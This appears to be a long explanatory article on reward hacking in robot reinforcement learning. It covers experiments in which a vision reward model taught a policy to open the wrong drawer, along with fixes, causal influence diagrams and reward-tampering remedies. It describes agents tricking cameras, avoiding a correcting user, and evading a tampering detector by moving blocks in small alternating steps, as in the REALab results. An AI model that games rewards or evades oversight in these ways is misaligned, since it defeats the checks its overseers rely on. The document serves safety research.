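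- The reward that Robometer's developers recommend for reinforcement learning, which pays for progress and stops paying once the estimated probability of success passes 0.6.
- The simulator's measure of task completion, which is the final opening of the middle drawer divided by 54 mm, up to 1.

The starting policy succeeded in 17.2% of rollouts, and 14.1% were wrong-object failures. The table shows the changes in percentage points:

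| Training reward | Success | Wrong-object failures | All rollouts that opened the upper drawer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 | +15.7 |
| RoboReward 8B | +5.9 | +11.6 | +14.7 |
| Robometer's recommended reward | +5.7 | +11.1 | +15.0 |
| Task completion | +13.9 | +1.6 | +5.0 |

All four rewards appear to have worked if you look only at the success column. The values in the last column are larger because they include rollouts that opened both drawers.

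Wrong-object failures rose by 9.2 to 13.5 points in the five Robometer runs and changed by −0.4 to +4.1 points in the five completion runs. All ten runs used the same starting policy, training algorithm and amount of practice, so the difference comes from the reward. If the reward made no difference, the chance of the five largest increases all falling in the same group would be 2 in 252, because there are 252 ways to divide ten runs into two groups of five.

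Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different starting policy and drawer layout. Training with Robometer raised success by 8.4 points and wrong-object failures by 3.8. Both could rise because training changed the outcome of many test rollouts that had previously failed in some other way. Across the five runs, 302 of these became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures. Only 45 rollouts went from success to wrong-object failure. The policy mostly learned to pull a drawer open, and it learned little from the reward about which one to open.

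### Results on a real arm

Luo and colleagues then ran the policies on a real arm without further training. They ran 40 trials for each of three training runs per reward, or 120 trials per reward, and another 120 for the starting policy.

| Policy | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on task completion | 20.0% | 10.0% |

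Wrong-object failures nearly tripled with Robometer. The 14.2-point gap between the two trained groups is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain, with a 95% interval of roughly 4 to 25 points. The evidence that Robometer training improved success on the real arm is weaker, because the interval for that change includes zero.

### How a good accuracy score hid the problem

AUROC, a common measure of a reward model's accuracy, is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for random scores. Robometer's AUROC on the starting policy's rollouts was 0.850. When Luo and colleagues compared successes with wrong-object failures alone, it was 0.539, barely better than chance.

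The overall figure is an average over the kinds of failure, weighted by how common they are. The starting policy failed 424 times. Of these rollouts, 72 (17.0%) were wrong-object failures and 352 (83.0%) were other failures, most of which made little progress. Robometer separated successes from the other failures with an AUROC of .914, so the overall figure is

```
0.170 × 0.539 + 0.830 × 0.914 = 0.850
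```

If Robometer had ranked every wrong-object failure above every success, the first term would be 0 and the overall AUROC would still be .76. These failures were common in the test data, unlike the upper-drawer rollouts in the earlier example. A larger test of the same kind would have given the same reassuring AUROC.

AUROC also doesn't measure the size of the differences between scores. A reward model that gives successes 0.51 and failures 0.49 has the same perfect AUROC as one that gives them 0.9 and 0.1, but it provides a much weaker training signal. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that, for almost any two accuracies, a reward model with the first can train a policy much more slowly than one with the second, because its rewards vary less across the initial policy's outputs.

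To find out what Robometer was responding to, Luo and colleagues kept the video frames fixed and changed only the instruction. They did this for 3,584 rollouts from the starting policy and six trained ones:

| Instruction given to Robometer | Average score when the middle drawer opened | Average score for wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Open the middle drawer | .679 | .619 |
| Open the top drawer | .747 | .602 |
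| Pick up the cup | .012 | .017 |

Changing the instruction to picking up a cup removed nearly all of Robometer's reward. But changing it to opening the top drawer raised the scores of rollouts that had opened the middle drawer, and these still scored higher than rollouts that had opened the top one. Robometer's score therefore depends on whether the instruction is about opening a drawer, but doesn't correctly reflect which drawer the instruction names. RoboReward had the same flaw.

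This also limits a safeguard that Wan and colleagues propose, which is to score the trained policy with a panel of verifiers it never trained on. If the panel's scores rise much less than the training reward, the policy has probably exploited that reward. But the panel needs verifiers that make different mistakes. RoboReward gave successes and wrong-object failures the same average score of .95, so on its own it would have missed the behaviour that Robometer rewarded.

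### The reweighting rule

A simple formula predicts which behaviours training will make more common. Let π₀(τ) be the probability that the starting policy produces rollout τ, and let r(τ) be its reward. Many training methods look for a new distribution π that earns a high reward without moving far from π₀:

```
maximize   average of r(τ) under π  −  β × KL(π, π₀)
```

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(τ)/π₀(τ)) under π. It is 0 when π and π₀ are identical and positive otherwise. A large β keeps the policy close to its starting behaviour, and a small β lets it move further away to increase reward.

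*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof of the solution for whole rollouts. Writing out the KL term and combining it with the reward turns the objective into

```
β × average under π of  log[ π₀(τ) exp(r(τ)/β) / π(τ) ]
```

Let Z be the sum of π₀(τ) exp(r(τ)/β) over all rollouts, and define

```
π*(τ) = π₀(τ) exp(r(τ)/β) / Z
```

Replacing π₀(τ) exp(r(τ)/β) with Z × π*(τ) gives

```
β log Z  −  β × KL(π, π*)
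```

The first term doesn't depend on π. The second is largest when the divergence is 0, which happens only when π equals π*. The best policy therefore has the same possible rollouts as the starting policy, with the probability of each multiplied by exp(reward/β) and divided by Z so that the probabilities add up to 1. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret this as Bayes' rule, with the starting policy as the prior and exp(reward/β) as the evidence.

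### Applying the rule to the drawer

On the starting policy's 512 rollouts, Robometer gave successes an average of .64 and wrong-object failures .61. The overall average was .32, which means that the other failures averaged about .18. With β = 0.5, a value chosen for illustration, the rule gives:

| Outcome | Rollouts before | Average score | exp(score/0.5) | Rollouts × weight | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
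| Success | 88 (17.2%) | .64 | 3.60 | 317 | 29.7% |
| Wrong-object failure | 72 (14.1%) | .61 | 3.39 | 244 | 22.9% |
| Other failure | 352 (68.7%) | .18 | 1.43 | 505 | 47.4% |

Successes score highest, but training still increases wrong-object failures by more than half. Both outcomes replace the low-scoring failures that made up most of the starting policy's behaviour. Training on a reward model that ranks the three outcomes correctly on average can therefore still make wrong-object failures more common.

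Using one average score per outcome is an approximation. The exact calculation averages exp(r/β) over the rollouts in each group, so high scores count for more. Suppose a tenth of the other failures scored .9 and the rest scored .1. Their average score would still be .18, but their average weight would be 1.70 instead of 1.43, and the predicted shares would fall to 27.3% for successes and 21.0% for wrong-object failures.

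Luo and colleagues reweighted all 512 rollouts individually and chose β to match the reward gain that training had produced. This predicted that success would rise by 9.7 points and wrong-object failures by 7.2. Over eight Robometer runs, including three from a repeat of the experiment, the measured increases were 10.0 and 10.2 points. Reweighting can only change how often existing behaviours occur, whereas training also produces new ones. The algorithm in these runs also limited the size of each update instead of solving the formula above. The rule therefore predicts the direction of a change better than its exact size.

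### Weak and strong optimization

When β is large, an outcome becomes more common if its average reward is higher than the average over all rollouts. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia derived this condition in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) to explain why language models trained on human preferences can become more likely to agree with a user's false belief. The condition holds in the drawer example, where the outcome's average reward is .61, well above the overall average of .32.

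When β is small, the highest scores dominate. In the experiment with the second starting policy, wrong-object failures averaged .70 and successes .63, so the ranking was wrong as well. Applying the same approximation to that policy gives:

| β | Success | Wrong-object failures | Other failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 23.0% | 16.6% | 60.4% |
| 0.5 | 35.7% | 29.7% | 34.6% |
| 0.1 | 40.5% | 58.8% | 0.7% |
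| 0.05 | 25.5% | 74.5% | 0.0% |
| 0.02 | 4.0% | 96.0% | 0.0% |

Success rises at first because there are many low-scoring failures to replace. Once those are almost gone, wrong-object failures can become more common only by replacing successes. An engineer who stopped training when success was highest would get a policy that opened the wrong drawer more often than the right one.

Luo and colleagues observed this second stage in a more restricted experiment, where training could only choose among 24 fixed sequences of random noise that the policy turns into movement. In one run, successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64, while wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54. In another, successes fell from 10 to 4 out of 64, while wrong-object failures rose from 14 to 53.

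### Competing behaviours in the stacking task

The rule has to change for the stacking task, because the starting policy usually chose a cube by its position. When Luo and colleagues swapped the two cubes, the policy mostly kept reaching for the same place and so stacked the other cube. Stacking the decoy therefore competes with stacking the target, so their scores are the ones to compare.

Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made from the second of the two positions. With a near-red decoy, position affected the score more than which cube was stacked. Luo and colleagues predicted that training with Robometer would increase decoy stacks if the decoy was in the second position and reduce them if the target was there. Decoy stacks rose from 20% to 69% of rollouts with the decoy in that position, and fell from 18% to 0% with the target there.

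They also trained with the near-red and blue decoys together, keeping the target in the first position. Robometer scored stacks of the blue decoy very low, so the first position had the higher average score across both colours. The policy couldn't easily learn a separate position for each colour, so the rule predicted that it would choose the target's position for both. After training, it stacked neither decoy. Adding the blue decoy to the training scenes prevented the failure with the near-red one, although the reward model was the same.

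### A check before training

The rule needs only the starting policy's rollouts, so Luo and colleagues turned it into a check that an engineer can run before training:

1. Run the starting policy once on the evaluation conditions.
2. Label each rollout as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every rollout with the proposed reward.
4. Reject the reward if wrong-object failures score higher, on average, than the rollouts they compete with. For the drawer, these are all rollouts. For stacking, they are the successful stacks.

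Its predictions held in all nine experiments where they ran it. Six of them are:

| Experiment | Average score of wrong-object failures | Average score of competing rollouts | Prediction | Wrong-object failures before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, Robometer | .61 | .32 | Increase | 14% → 25% |
| Drawer, RoboReward 8B | .95 | .79 | Increase | 14% → 26% |
| Drawer, repaired Robometer | .19 | .27 | No increase | 14% → 16% |
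| Stacking, decoy second, Robometer | .67 | .55 | Increase | 20% → 69% |
| Stacking, decoy first, Robometer | .52 | .73 | No increase | 18% → 0% |
| Stacking, decoy second, repaired Robometer | .01 | .55 | No increase | 20% → 0% |

The change from 14% to 16% is no larger than the change under the task-completion reward. Seven of the nine predictions came before training. The other two were for the drawer experiments with Robometer's success score, and those experiments had prompted the explanation.

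The check used between 120 and 512 rollouts, few enough for a person to label by watching videos, while one training run used 5,040. On videos of the starting policy on the real arm, Robometer's scores averaged .59 for wrong-object failures and .10 across all rollouts, so the check would have rejected Robometer there too.

Step 4 requires the engineer to work out which behaviours compete. With the decoy in the first position, decoy stacks scored .52, above the overall average of .34, so comparing them with all rollouts would have given the wrong prediction. Luo and colleagues chose the right comparison before training because they had studied how the policy selected a cube, but someone with a new task might not know how their policy makes such choices.

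The check can also miss a type of failure that usually scores low but occasionally scores very high. Suppose 95% of wrong-object failures score .1, the other 5% score 1.0, and all other rollouts score .2. The wrong-object average is .145, which is below .2, so the reward passes. But at β = 0.1, the average weight exp(r/β) is about 1,100 for wrong-object failures and 7.4 for the rest, so training would strongly favour the failures. The check also can't detect a failure that the starting policy never produces, like the feeding robot's learned behaviour of moving its spoon behind a person's head.

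### Changing the reward

Training more gently only delays the problem. In the second drawer experiment, wrong-object failures rose at every checkpoint as the policy's behaviour changed from where it started. Limiting that change can keep a policy out of rare situations, such as stopping on an on-ramp, but opening the wrong drawer was not rare, since the policy was already doing it in about one rollout in six.

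Labeled examples can fix the reward. Luo and colleagues trained a small classifier on 384 rollouts that the simulator had labeled as successes or failures. Training the second starting policy on this classifier raised its success rate by 15.8 points, about twice the gain with Robometer, without increasing wrong-object failures. Multiplying the classifier's output by Robometer's score gave no further benefit. A general reward model may therefore add little when someone can label attempts at a single task.

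The choice of rollouts to label also matters. Dandapanthula and colleagues recommend sampling from a version of the model already optimized against the flawed reward, with extra weight on its rarer outputs, because harmful mistakes are likely to appear there. In tests on clinical notes and on sycophancy, correcting the reward with these labels reduced reward hacking, while using labels on the original model's outputs did not. A robotics team could do something similar by first training a policy in simulation, then labeling its rollouts.

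### Putting the other objects back

Luo and colleagues also developed a repair that needs no labels. It keeps the same reward model and changes the pictures it receives:

1. The robot finishes a rollout in the simulator.
2. For each of the eight video frames that Robometer will score, the program restores the simulator's state at that moment.
3. It puts every object that the instruction doesn't name back in its starting position. For the drawer task, these are the upper and lower drawers. The robot and the middle drawer stay where they were.
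4. It renders the frames again and gives them to Robometer with the original instruction.

In the original video, the robot moves the upper drawer, which changes the image and raises the reward. The program intervenes on this evidence by setting the drawer's position in the image regardless of what the robot does, so the robot can no longer earn reward by moving that drawer. The new frames are counterfactual because they show the same arm movement as if the upper drawer had stayed still. They may show something physically impossible, such as the gripper pulling on a handle that isn't there, but they only have to give Robometer the right evidence.

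On the starting policy's rollouts, the average score for wrong-object failures fell from .61 to .19, while the average for successes fell only from .64 to .61. Training on the new scores raised success on the drawer task by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9 points, almost the same changes as training on task completion produced. In the stacking arrangement where Robometer had increased decoy stacks to 69%, the policy stacked no decoys and its success rate rose from 19% to 82%.

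On the real arm, policies trained with the repaired reward had wrong-object failures in 10.8% of 120 trials, compared with 24.2% for policies trained on the original Robometer score. The policies trained with the repaired reward succeeded in 18.3% of their trials. Those trials took place after the others instead of alternating with them, so a gradual change in the equipment could have affected the comparison.

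In one control, rendering the frames again without moving any objects did not fix the problem. There were still 47 to 91 decoy stacks in 128 rollouts, so the reset made the difference. In a second control, Luo and colleagues gave no reward whenever an unnamed object had moved more than 1 mm. In 85 of the starting policy's 88 successes on the drawer task, the robot had also moved another drawer that far, and training with this rule cut successes from 88 to 25.

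The repaired reward ignores the upper drawer, so it doesn't discourage the robot from opening it. A rollout that opens both drawers gets nearly the same frames as one that opens only the middle drawer, so leaving the upper drawer alone still requires a separate penalty or limit. The method could also fail when the robot has to move an object that the instruction doesn't mention, such as a chair blocking the cabinet, because the new frames would still show the chair in the way after the robot moved it.

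The repair needs a simulator that can restore and change the scene, so it can't be applied directly to video from a real robot. In such a simulator, an engineer could often measure success directly, as the task-completion reward did, with equally good results. The repair is most useful when success is hard to define in code but easy to see, and the simulator records where every object is. Luo and colleagues have tested it on two simulated tasks, but have tried only the drawer task on a real arm.

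## Causal diagrams of the robot, its sensors and its reward

Luo and colleagues could repair Robometer's reward because they knew how the upper drawer affected it. The robot moved the drawer, the drawer changed the picture, and the picture raised the score. Several researchers have proposed drawing such chains of cause and effect before training, so that a designer can see what a robot could change to raise its reward.

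### Goals about the world and goals about sensors

"Open the middle drawer" describes a state of the world, but a reward computed from a camera depends on a picture. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes environmental goals, which concern the world, from goals about sensor readings. In the paper's example, a system has to put food in a room. A camera and a scale monitor the room, and a person presses a button on seeing food. The system could earn the same reward by holding a printed picture of a sandwich up to the camera, putting a rock of the right weight on the scale and tricking the person into pressing the button.

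Examples of real sandwiches can't rule this out, because they fit both ways of earning the reward. More sensors would make the trick harder, but Taylor and colleagues doubt that adding them would work against a highly capable system.

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a system that learned a reward from people's choices between pairs of short video clips. One simulated robot was supposed to grasp an object, but it learned to trick people by holding its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth.

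### Drawing the reward process

A causal influence diagram is a causal graph with three kinds of node, which Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, define as follows:

- A decision node is something the policy chooses. Arrows into it show what information the policy has when it chooses.
- A utility node is a quantity that the policy is trained to maximize. It has no outgoing arrows.
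- A chance node is any other variable.

The graph can't contain loops, so a variable that changes over time needs a separate node for each time step. For a single step of the drawer task, the diagram might be:

```
arm motion → drawer position → image → reward
arm motion → view → image
arm motion → reward program → reward
```

Arm motion is the decision and reward is the utility. "View" covers everything that affects how the drawer looks in the image, such as the camera's angle and anything in front of the lens. "Reward program" means the code and network weights that turn the image into a number. The robot might affect this program by influencing the people whose labels are used to retrain the network.

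Everitt, Carey and colleagues then define an instrumental control incentive. Their definition considers what would happen to the expected reward if a different arm motion affected only one variable, X, and whatever depends on X. There is an incentive to control X if, for every optimal policy (one that earns the highest possible expected reward), some such motion would change the expected reward. The incentive is a property of the setup and doesn't require the robot to want anything.

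They proved that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision through X to the utility. Without such a path, the arm's motion can't affect the reward through X, whatever the rules for the variables are, so the diagram rules out an incentive. With a path, some rules would create an incentive, but the actual rules may not, so the diagram alone can't confirm one.

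All four chance nodes in the drawer diagram lie on such a path. The designer wants the robot to control the drawer's position, and must also let the robot affect the image, because the drawer appears in it. The robot may also have incentives to control the view and the reward program, which the designer does not want.

If the reward comes from a distance sensor behind the middle drawer, no path runs from the upper drawer to the reward, so the robot has no incentive to move the upper drawer. The robot may still knock it open as a side effect, which the test does not cover. With Robometer, the upper drawer also appears in the image, which creates a path to the reward. Re-rendering the frames removed the arrow from the upper drawer to the image.

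### Tampering with the function or its inputs

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) divides reward tampering into two types. Reward function tampering changes the reward program or the process that updates it. For example, some versions of a *Super Mario* game have a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves, and a capable game-playing system could use it to set its own score. Input tampering changes how task-relevant facts appear in the reward program's input. For example, a self-driving car might find a fault in its GPS receiver that makes the car appear to have reached its destination.

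A robot that turns the scoring camera toward a photograph of an open drawer tampers with the input. If it hides its failures from the operator who retrains the classifier, it tampers with the reward function. The simulated hand also tampered with the input, because its position made the image misleading about whether it held the object.

A camera always shows whatever is in front of it, even a photograph, so the definition of input tampering refers to facts that matter to the task. The designer must also decide how much the view may vary, since an arm reaching for a handle normally hides part of the cabinet.

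Robometer wrongly gave high scores for opening the upper drawer, even though the camera showed the cabinet correctly and nobody had altered the reward model. Preventing either type of tampering would therefore not have fixed the error.

Giving the policy and the reward program separate cameras can strengthen the incentive for input tampering. The robot can then cover the scoring camera without losing the information it needs to act, which it would lose by covering a shared camera.

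### Using the present reward function

An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm maximizes the rewards that the reward program will give at each future step, even if the robot has changed the program by then. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed scoring the whole plan with the present program instead. If θ_t is the program at time t and k is the present time, the algorithm would then maximize the sum of R(s_t; θ_k) instead of the sum of R(s_t; θ_t).

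Suppose the robot could change its reward program to award 10 for a closed drawer. The ordinary return would include the 10, but the present program would give that future a 0. Scoring futures with the present program removes the diagram's arrow from the later reward program to the reward that the robot is maximizing.

Another path remains, because the later program affects the robot's later actions, which affect the drawer. Suppose the present program mistakenly rewards opening the upper drawer, and an operator is on the way to correct the program. A plan to avoid the operator would score higher under the present program. To remove this path too, the robot can plan as if it would follow the present program forever. It then has no reason to prevent the correction or to seek it.

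Everitt, Hutter and colleagues illustrate the difference in a grid world where an agent is supposed to collect diamonds. The program initially rewards rocks by mistake. A user corrects it if the agent passes by, and two switches also change the rewards for rocks and diamonds. They worked out what an optimal agent would do:

| What the agent maximizes | Best behaviour |
|---|---|
| Rewards from whatever program is in place at each step | Sets both switches to give rewards, then collects rocks and diamonds |
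| Present program, allowing for later changes | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| Present program, ignoring later changes | Leaves the switches alone, doesn't avoid the user, and collects diamonds |

The third result assumes that the program affects the world only through the agent's actions, which would be false if other people could read the program and react to it. It also assumes that the program scores only the state of the world, not the program itself. The remedy doesn't address input tampering, because the path through the view is still there.

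### Basing the reward on an inferred state

In 2012, Bill Hibbard proposed computing the reward from the agent's estimate of the state of the world instead of its raw observations. Suppose a robot rewarded for opening a drawer sees that the drawer is shut, then covers its camera lens with a photograph of an open one. A model that predicts future images well has to keep track of the real drawer, because the drawer will reappear if the photograph comes off. A reward based on the model's estimate would therefore stay low.

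Computing the reward from the robot's estimate, instead of directly from the image, puts a node for that estimate between the image and the reward. A path from the image to the reward still exists, so the diagram alone doesn't rule out input tampering. The remedy works only if the model correctly discounts the misleading image and the reward program's reading of the model's estimate is correct. Retraining can break this by changing what the model's outputs mean. For example, (0.9, 0.1) might mean that the drawer is probably open in one version of the model and probably shut in the next. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues therefore have the robot plan with its current model as well as its current reward function.

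Taylor and colleagues sketched a way to find a suitable description of the state. A person puts a real sandwich in the room, and the resulting state is the goal G. The score of any other state s is −‖φ(s) − φ(G)‖², where φ is a short list of features chosen to predict future observations. A printed picture of a sandwich looks real until the camera moves, so good features should distinguish it from a real sandwich.

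This fails if the system connects its inputs to a virtual reality in which every future observation looks right. Taylor and colleagues suggest, but did not test, requiring the features to change slowly. Just before entering the virtual reality, the system could still have seen that there was no sandwich, so the features at that moment should be far from those of the goal. If they can only change slowly, they will still be far from the goal just afterwards.

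### Asking about an action the robot didn't take

In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), the policy independently generates two actions at each step. The robot carries out one, and a supervisor scores how good the other would have been. The training algorithm uses that score to update the policy only for the scored action.

Suppose the robot can pull the drawer, which deserves a score of 1, or tilt the camera, which deserves 0 but adds 10 to whatever score arrives at that step. The policy chooses each half the time. The average scores are:

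| Action | Scored when the robot takes it | Scored independently |
|---|---|---|
| Pull the drawer | 1 | 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 6 |
| Tilt the camera | 0 + 10 = 10 | 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5 |

Independent scoring raises both averages by 5, so pulling stays ahead by the correct amount. In the diagram, the queried action has no arrow to the view, which only the executed action can change.

The same reasoning works for a policy gradient, a training method that adjusts the policy in proportion to score × ∇log π. Let k be the queried action, δ(s, k) its true score in state s, and c the amount that tampering adds. The average update is

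```
E[(δ(s, k) + c) ∇log π(k | s)]
  = E[δ(s, k) ∇log π(k | s)] + E[c] × E[∇log π(k | s)]
```

The expression splits this way because c depends on the executed action, which is independent of k. The last factor is 0 because the action probabilities always add up to 1, so tampering does not affect the average update.

The proof holds only if tampering adds the same amount to every query. If tilting the camera adds 10 only to queries about tilting, the averages become 1 for pulling and 5 for tilting. Training then favours tilting whenever the policy already tilts in more than 10% of steps. Uesato and colleagues suspect that their method can still work when such actions are rare enough.

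The supervisor also has a harder job because the algorithm maximizes only the immediate score. Each score therefore has to reflect an action's long-term consequences, including for actions that nobody sees. Individual motor commands would be hard to judge this way, so Uesato and colleagues suggest having people score proposed goal locations instead.

### The REALab experiment

Uesato and colleagues tested decoupled approval in REALab, a simulated 3D world that stores rewards and other feedback in physical objects. The distance between two blocks represents a number, so an agent can change its feedback by pushing or throwing a block. In the main task, the agent collects small apples worth 1 each and then unlocks a door to reach a large apple worth 10. An episode counts as tampering if the feedback the agent receives ever differs from the true feedback by more than 10.

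| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Q-learning, approval of the action taken | 26% | 9.5 |
| Q-learning, decoupled approval | 12% | 11.9 |
| Policy gradient, approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Policy gradient, decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
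| Ordinary reinforcement learning, reward not stored in blocks | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent in the last row had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6% is roughly the rate of accidental tampering. Decoupled approval with a policy gradient matched that rate. Much of the improvement over ordinary reinforcement learning came from approval itself, because an agent that maximizes only its immediate score gains nothing by preparing to tamper later. But without decoupling, agents still tampered when they came across a block on the way to an apple.

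The tampering detector caught every episode with tampering when tested on an agent that hadn't been used to train it. But an agent later trained with the detector's penalty learned to move the two blocks alternately, a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

The approval scores in these experiments came from a network trained on the true reward, not from people, and training took about 100 million steps. The results therefore show what decoupling can do when the supervisor's judgments are very good and plentiful. *REALab* (2020), which introduced the platform, notes that the platform's blocks are less involved in the task than a human supervisor would be in real life, which makes tampering less likely in the simulation.

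### Learning a reward that the robot can't influence

When a robot learns its reward from people while it works, it may be able to affect what it learns. Stuart Armstrong and colleagues (2020) call a learning process uninfluenceable if the robot's actions can't change its expected result.

Suppose the robot gives equal probability to two possibilities, that the operator wants any drawer open or only the middle one. It opens the upper drawer and the operator approves or disapproves. With a clear view, the operator approves with probability 0.9 in the first case and 0.1 in the second. If the arm blocks the view, the operator approves with probability 0.9 in both cases. Bayes' rule gives the robot's new probability that any drawer will do:

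| Situation | After approval | After disapproval | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear view | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Blocked view, which the robot takes into account | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Blocked view, which the robot ignores | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.82 |

Blocking the view biases the robot's conclusion in the third row but not in the first two, where the average stays at 0.5.

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues describe two ways to build such a process. In direct learning, the reward depends on what the person wants, and their feedback is only evidence about this. The diagram has no arrow from the feedback to the reward, so the robot can gain from changing the feedback only by making it more informative. But the robot never observes what the person wants, so it can't learn from data how the feedback depends on those wishes and on its own behaviour. The designer has to specify this relationship, and a mistake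 like the one in the third row makes the learning process influenceable again.

The other way is to use the reward function that would have resulted if the robot had followed a fixed, safe policy, such as keeping its arm out of the operator's view. The robot has to predict this reward function, and it may ignore a useful correction that the operator would not have made if the robot had followed that policy.

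Both methods leave an incentive to gather information, which is usually desirable but could lead a robot to pester or pressure people for answers.

### Leaving some paths out of the objective

A path-specific objective gives the robot no credit for effects that travel along chosen paths in the causal diagram. Ward, Everitt and colleagues illustrate this in an Alignment Forum post with a system that recommends content. The designer wants the system to suggest things the user will like without trying to change the user's preferences. The designer therefore calculates the objective as if a baseline action, rather than the system's real action, had affected those preferences.

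The earlier model of the drawer scene shows how this works. Its reward is the average of the drawer's position and the arm's motion, divided by 100, because the arm also affects the image directly. A path-specific objective uses a baseline arm motion of 0 in the direct arrow to the image and the actual motion everywhere else:

| Rollout | Ordinary reward | Path-specific reward |
|---|---|---|
| Arm pulls 60 mm, drawer opens 60 mm | 0.60 | 0.30 |
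| Arm pulls 60 mm, drawer locked | 0.30 | 0 |

Only the drawer's movement now earns reward. The re-rendered frames used a similar substitution, with the other drawers in their starting positions.

A path-specific objective differs from a penalty on the robot's impact. Ward and colleagues note that a recommender penalized for changing the user's preferences might try to stop the user from developing new interests. A path-specific objective gives it no reason to change or preserve those preferences. The robot could still block the camera by accident. The designer also needs the rule behind each arrow to calculate what the image would have shown. Ward and colleagues leave extending the method to several time steps for later work.

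### A test with simulated sensor faults

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, developed a practical version of the idea of using the present reward function. The agent starts with a set of experience that contains no reward hacking, and learns a reward model and a value function from it. It then processes each new step of experience as follows:

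1. If the reward is close to what the reward model predicted, the program adds the step to the training data.
2. Otherwise, it trains two copies of the policy for the same number of updates, one with the new step and one without.
3. It runs both copies and scores them with the present reward model and value function.
4. It keeps the step if the copy trained with it scores at least as well as the other. If not, it discards the step and resets the environment.

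Suppose a fault gives the robot a reward of 50 for holding its gripper still beside the cabinet. The copy trained on that step learns to hold still. The current reward model was not trained on the fault and gives little reward for holding still, so this copy scores lower than one that opens drawers, and the program discards the step.

If every score is within ε of the true return, a step that the program keeps can lower the true return by at most 2ε. The loss reaches 2ε when one copy's score is ε too high and the other's is ε too low.

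Opryshko and colleagues tested the method in four grid worlds and on three simulated robots with faulty rewards:

- A two-jointed arm received 50 for keeping its tip in a small region for 15 steps, as if it were holding down a button.
- A four-legged robot received a bonus of ten times the contact force when it ran fast and hit the ground hard. This imitated a motion sensor that overestimates speed after strong impacts.
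- A running robot received a bonus when it moved fast with its front end close to the ground, where an optical speed sensor would give false readings.

Ordinary algorithms learned to exploit the faulty rewards. In all seven environments, agents trained with the new method did about as well on the intended task as agents trained on the true reward.

A simpler method did nearly as well. Opryshko and colleagues froze the reward model after the initial stage and trained on its output without checking any steps. Performance matched training on the true reward in five of the seven environments, including all three robots, so the robot tests give little evidence that the check is necessary. The check made a clear difference in one grid world, where the policy learned to exploit errors in the frozen model.

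In the remaining grid world, an agent has to water tomatoes, and a bucket makes every tomato look watered. The full method avoided the bucket only when the researchers gave it a model that tracked the real tomatoes. This matches the diagram, because using the current reward function doesn't remove the path through the view.

Training the robots took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long as usual. The method also depends on its initial data. For the three robots, random movements were enough because they rarely triggered the faults. But if the initial reward model gives a high score for opening the upper drawer, the check has no basis for rejecting that behaviour. Even a purely visual change can make detection less reliable, as happened in one grid world when the number of supervisors shown rose from one to ten.

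### When the diagram is wrong

A designer who leaves the view out of the drawer diagram will find no path for input tampering, and the test won't reveal the omission. Everitt, Carey and colleagues acknowledge that the causal relationships have to be known in advance, but reply that many follow from the system's design. For instance, an engineer who connects a camera to a reward program knows that the diagram needs an arrow between them.

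Drawing the diagram also makes assumptions easier to check. Leaving out an arrow means assuming that changing one variable won't directly affect another. If the diagram shows the arm affecting the image only by moving the drawer, the earlier trial with the locked drawer would show that an arrow is missing. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues say that the assumptions behind their remedies would have been easy to miss without careful causal modelling. But an engineer can run such a trial only on variables they have thought of, and those may not include the ceiling lights.

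Uesato and colleagues raise the further difficulty that a diagram assumes the designer knows what the training algorithm maximizes. Their Q-learning method includes a correction for how often the policy selects each action for feedback. Tampering occurred in 19% of episodes without the correction and 12% with it, although the feedback function was the same. A diagram of the reward process would be identical in both cases.

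The diagrams also don't show how strong an incentive is. The same path represents both an arm that slightly shades the drawer and one that knocks the camera over. Relationships that change over time are also hard to draw. For example, a camera mount may work loose, so that the arm's vibrations start to move the picture. Estimating the strength of each effect requires data from the robot, and some researchers also use this data to learn which arrows belong in the diagram.

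## Learning a causal model of the robot's surroundings

A robot might find arrows that a designer has left out of a causal diagram by acting on its surroundings and recording what changes. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose the variables, such as the position of each drawer and of the gripper.
2. Collect data, usually recordings of a robot or a person doing tasks.
3. Propose a graph that fits the data, with a rule for each variable.
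4. Intervene on one variable and check whether the others respond as the graph predicts.

The last step matters because several graphs often fit the same recordings equally well.

### Two drawers that move together

Suppose a robot has tried 100 times to open the middle drawer. Both drawers moved in 40 attempts, only the middle one moved in 10, and neither moved in 50. Three graphs could explain this:

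- **middle → upper:** a hidden catch on the middle drawer often drags the upper one along.
- **upper → middle:** the upper drawer drags the middle one.
- **middle ← arm → upper:** the arm often brushes the upper drawer while pulling the middle one.

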